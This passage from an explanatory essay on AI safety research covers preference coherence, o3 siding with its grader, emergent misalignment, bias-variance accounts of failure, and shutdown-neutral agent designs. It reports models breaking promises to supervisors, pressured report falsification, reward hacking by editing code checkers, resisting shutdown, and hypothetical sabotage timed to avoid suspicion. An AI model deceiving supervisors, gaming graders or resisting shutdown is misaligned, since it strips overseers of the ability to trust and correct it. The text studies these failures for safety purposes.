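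Other studies have found less consistency. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though fewer when models used more reasoning. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found substantial incoherence that remained under further testing. Andrews takes this to mean that the strength of the original finding is still contested.

A model forced to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. Averaging over both orders of the options causes a related problem, because a model that always answers "A" scores 50% for each event, just as an indifferent model would. A better test would be to improve one event slightly and check whether the model's choice changes, as with the dollar added to the egg. Most of these preferences are also answers to hypothetical questions, which may not match what a model does when it has tools and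 a task.

The results only partly support the argument that coherence makes a model with bad goals more dangerous. They suggest that preferences can become more consistent without training aimed at consistency, and that some of these preferences are undesirable. But larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, so greater consistency did not go with worse values in every respect. Consistent preferences may even be easier to correct. Training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including in scenarios it had not trained on.

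### How training can produce the wrong goal

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen an unintended goal comes from OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what o3 believed about its grader to test whether o3 follows its developers' intentions or the grader's preferences.

They did this with thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader favours one harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and another authority (users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law) favours the opposite. A second set reverses the preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described only which style each authority favoured, never how an AI system behaved, so the model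 had no behaviour to imitate.

If R is the share of programs that use a style, the result is the difference in log odds between the two copies:

logit R(grader wants it, other authority doesn't) − logit R(other authority wants it, grader doesn't)

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers measured this for three styles at four stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during training. Its choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

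A second experiment gave the model a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
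| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% rate at the late stage was close to the rate before the model saw any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to break promises. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its promises. The pattern also appeared on a task in which the model was pressured to falsify a report.

This experiment is also a causal test of whether the model acts on a belief. The model's actions followed its belief about the grader much more closely late in training than early on. By that measure, the later version was more coherent, and it was also more willing to deceive a supervisor. The premises of the danger argument can therefore all be true of the same model.

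The evidence comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the training rewarded capabilities rather than agreement between beliefs and actions, so it doesn't show that decision training would have the same effect. The quality of the grader may matter more than the kind of task. Højmark and colleagues also tested models from Redwood Research that had learned to get reward by editing the files that checked their code. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the altered version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the altered version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. A decision task whose grader can be fooled could also teach a model to favour what the grader prefers. For example, the grader might accept a stated belief that the model has adjusted to suit its action.

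Supervised fine-tuning on bad behaviour in one narrow subject can also make a model behave badly in others. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained separate versions of open models on replies that gave users risky financial advice, gave them bad medical advice, or encouraged them to take up dangerous sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects, including what they would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated up to 40% of the answers as harmful or hostile to people. More than 99% were "coherent", which here means only that they made sense as replies.

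This matters for decision training because its example answers can look careless out of context. When unneeded support costs ten times as much as a missed dropout, the right answer is to refuse help to a student with an 85% chance of leaving. A model could learn from this to disregard students, though the stated costs probably make that less likely because they give a reason for the refusal. Betley and colleagues (2025), who first showed this kind of spread, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models did not develop the wider bad behaviour when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A developer who trains a model on decisions should still check its answers to unrelated questions afterwards.

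### Failures that serve no goal

Leaving a model incoherent can also cause harm. A hospital assistant that treats one patient and turns away another with the same symptoms and the same stated risk can kill somebody without pursuing any goal, and its developers would find it hard to predict when. If most serious failures are of this kind, training for coherence would prevent more harm than it caused.

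Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study which kind of failure to expect. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between runs. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance. With squared errors, it is

variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a student's true chance of leaving is 20%. A model that always answers 5% has a squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225, all of it from bias. A model that alternates between 5% and 35% has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance.

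Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that making models larger is unlikely, on its own, to eliminate incoherent failures. If so, a capable model given a long task may be more likely to blunder than to carry out a hostile plan.

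The result for long tasks is more informative than it first appears. Suppose each of T steps adds a constant error b in the same direction and an independent random error with variance σ². The total bias is Tb and the total variance is Tσ², so the incoherent share is

Tσ² / (T²b² + Tσ²) = σ² / (Tb² + σ²)

This falls as T grows, because a steady pull adds up while random errors partly cancel. If a model steadily pursued a wrong goal, its failures should therefore look more coherent on longer tasks. The researchers found the opposite, which is some evidence against a steady pull in the tasks they used. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one early mistake can lead to others, which makes variance grow faster than in this calculation.

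Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, though, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If training cuts squared bias from 0.09 to 0.01 and variance from 0.03 to 0.01, the share rises from 25% to 50%. A higher share therefore doesn't mean that the model has become more erratic.

Bias and variance are also unreliable signs of whether a model has a goal. A model that always misreads the same column of a table is biased but has no hidden goal, while a model that sabotages one task in ten, chosen at random to avoid suspicion, has a goal and high variance. The accounts agent at the start of this section would behave differently under different auditors because of its goal.

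Variance is also easier to reduce than bias, because averaging five independent estimates cuts the variance to a fifth and leaves the bias unchanged. A hospital could average risk estimates this way, but it can't do the same with an irreversible action that it takes only once. Coherence training is therefore most useful for preventing accidents in tasks where a model gets only one attempt, which are also the tasks where a bad goal would do the most damage.

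### Preferences with deliberate gaps

Thornley's point about incomplete preferences has led to a proposal for making an agent competent without giving it a reason to resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for such an agent. People must be able to turn it off safely, it must neither block nor force use of the shutdown mechanism, and it must work effectively the rest of the time.

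Ordinary coherent agents have trouble with the second requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out conditions under which Thornley proved this. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, it plans ahead by working backwards from later choices, and it cares about interfering with the shutdown button only because of the results. Such an agent tries to prevent shutdown if it expects to achieve more by continuing, and tries to cause it if it expects to achieve more by stopping. It leaves the button alone only when it has no preference between the results. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that some frontier models do resist shutdown when they have an unfinished task.

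*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they operate for the same length of time. For example, suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of being switched off at noon with 10 tasks done, and otherwise finishes 20 by evening. It can reduce the chance of shutdown to 10% by giving up one task.

| | If it stops at noon | If it runs until evening | Average |
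|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 15 |
| Interferes with the switch | 9 tasks | 19 tasks | 18 |

An assistant that maximises the average number of tasks interferes with the switch, because interfering averages 18 tasks and leaving it alone averages 15. An assistant with Thornley's preferences compares noon outcomes only with other noon outcomes, and does the same for evening. Interfering is worse in both columns, so this assistant leaves the switch alone. It still prefers 10 tasks to 9, which keeps it useful.

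Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train such preferences. An agent plays the same short game many times, collecting coins, and can choose between a short and a long version. Its reward is the share of the available coins that it collects, reduced each time it repeats a length it has already chosen. A simplified version with two rounds shows the effect. Suppose the second round pays only 0.9 times as much if it has the same length as the first, and the agent collects every coin. If it chooses the long version with probability p and can't remember the previous round, its average total is

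2 − 0.1 × [p² + (1 − p)²]

Always choosing the long version gives a reward of 1.9, while choosing either version with equal probability gives the maximum, 1.95. The agent also earns more by collecting more coins in whichever version it plays, so the reward favours performing well at either length and choosing between lengths at random.

In the experiments, simple agents in grid worlds learned to do both. Those agents were not language models, so the results don't show whether a model that can read about shutdown, and reason about why someone is offering the choice, would learn the same preferences. Choosing at random also doesn't prove that an agent has a gap, since an indifferent agent might do the same. To tell the two apart, one would have to make the long version slightly better and check whether the agent still chose at random.

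Prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) could be adapted for such a test. A language model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a shutdown whose length is rated from 0 to 10. A model with Thornley's preferences should always choose 2 over 1, because neither involves shutdown. It should choose at random between 2 and 3, and keep doing so if the prize for 3 rises to 4 points. A model that switched to 3 every time would be trading points against shutdown like an ordinary maximiser. But the prompts include an instruction to maximise points, so choosing 3 might only show that the model follows instructions. A test of the model's own preferences would have to leave that instruction out.

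An agent might also find a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose it has no preference between A and B, but prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. It has an equal chance of starting with A, which it can exchange for B+, or with B, which it can exchange for A+. If it never exchanges, it has an equal chance of ending with A or B. If it always exchanges, it has an equal chance of ending with A+ or B+, which is better by its own standards. An agent that plans ahead could therefore adopt a rule that treats A and B as equally good. If A and B were a short and a long period of operation, the agent would then be willing to influence its own shutdown for a small reward. Thornley's policy protects an agent from certain losses but doesn't remove this incentive.

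### Coherent beliefs without open-ended goals

Mathematically, a model with coherent beliefs need not pursue goals without limit. A forecaster can give a student a 20% chance of leaving and an 80% chance of staying without caring which happens. A model can also apply supplied utilities to one decision without having any preference about the next. Developers can encourage this by often reversing the utilities in training, rewarding the model for saying when a utility is missing, and keeping rewards from depending on results many steps later.

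These limits would remove much of what people want from agents. A model that considers only the current decision won't pay for an interview that would improve a later decision, so it loses the gains that bandit agents get from exploring. An assistant with no preference between stopping at noon and working until evening may stop early when nobody wants it to. People would have to supply more of the costs themselves and decide when the assistant should continue.

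The limits also apply only to the model. A short program can ask a well-calibrated adviser for one decision after another, act on each answer and feed back the result. Together, the program and the adviser can pursue a long-term goal that the adviser doesn't have, so developers also need to restrict what the program can do and how long it can run.
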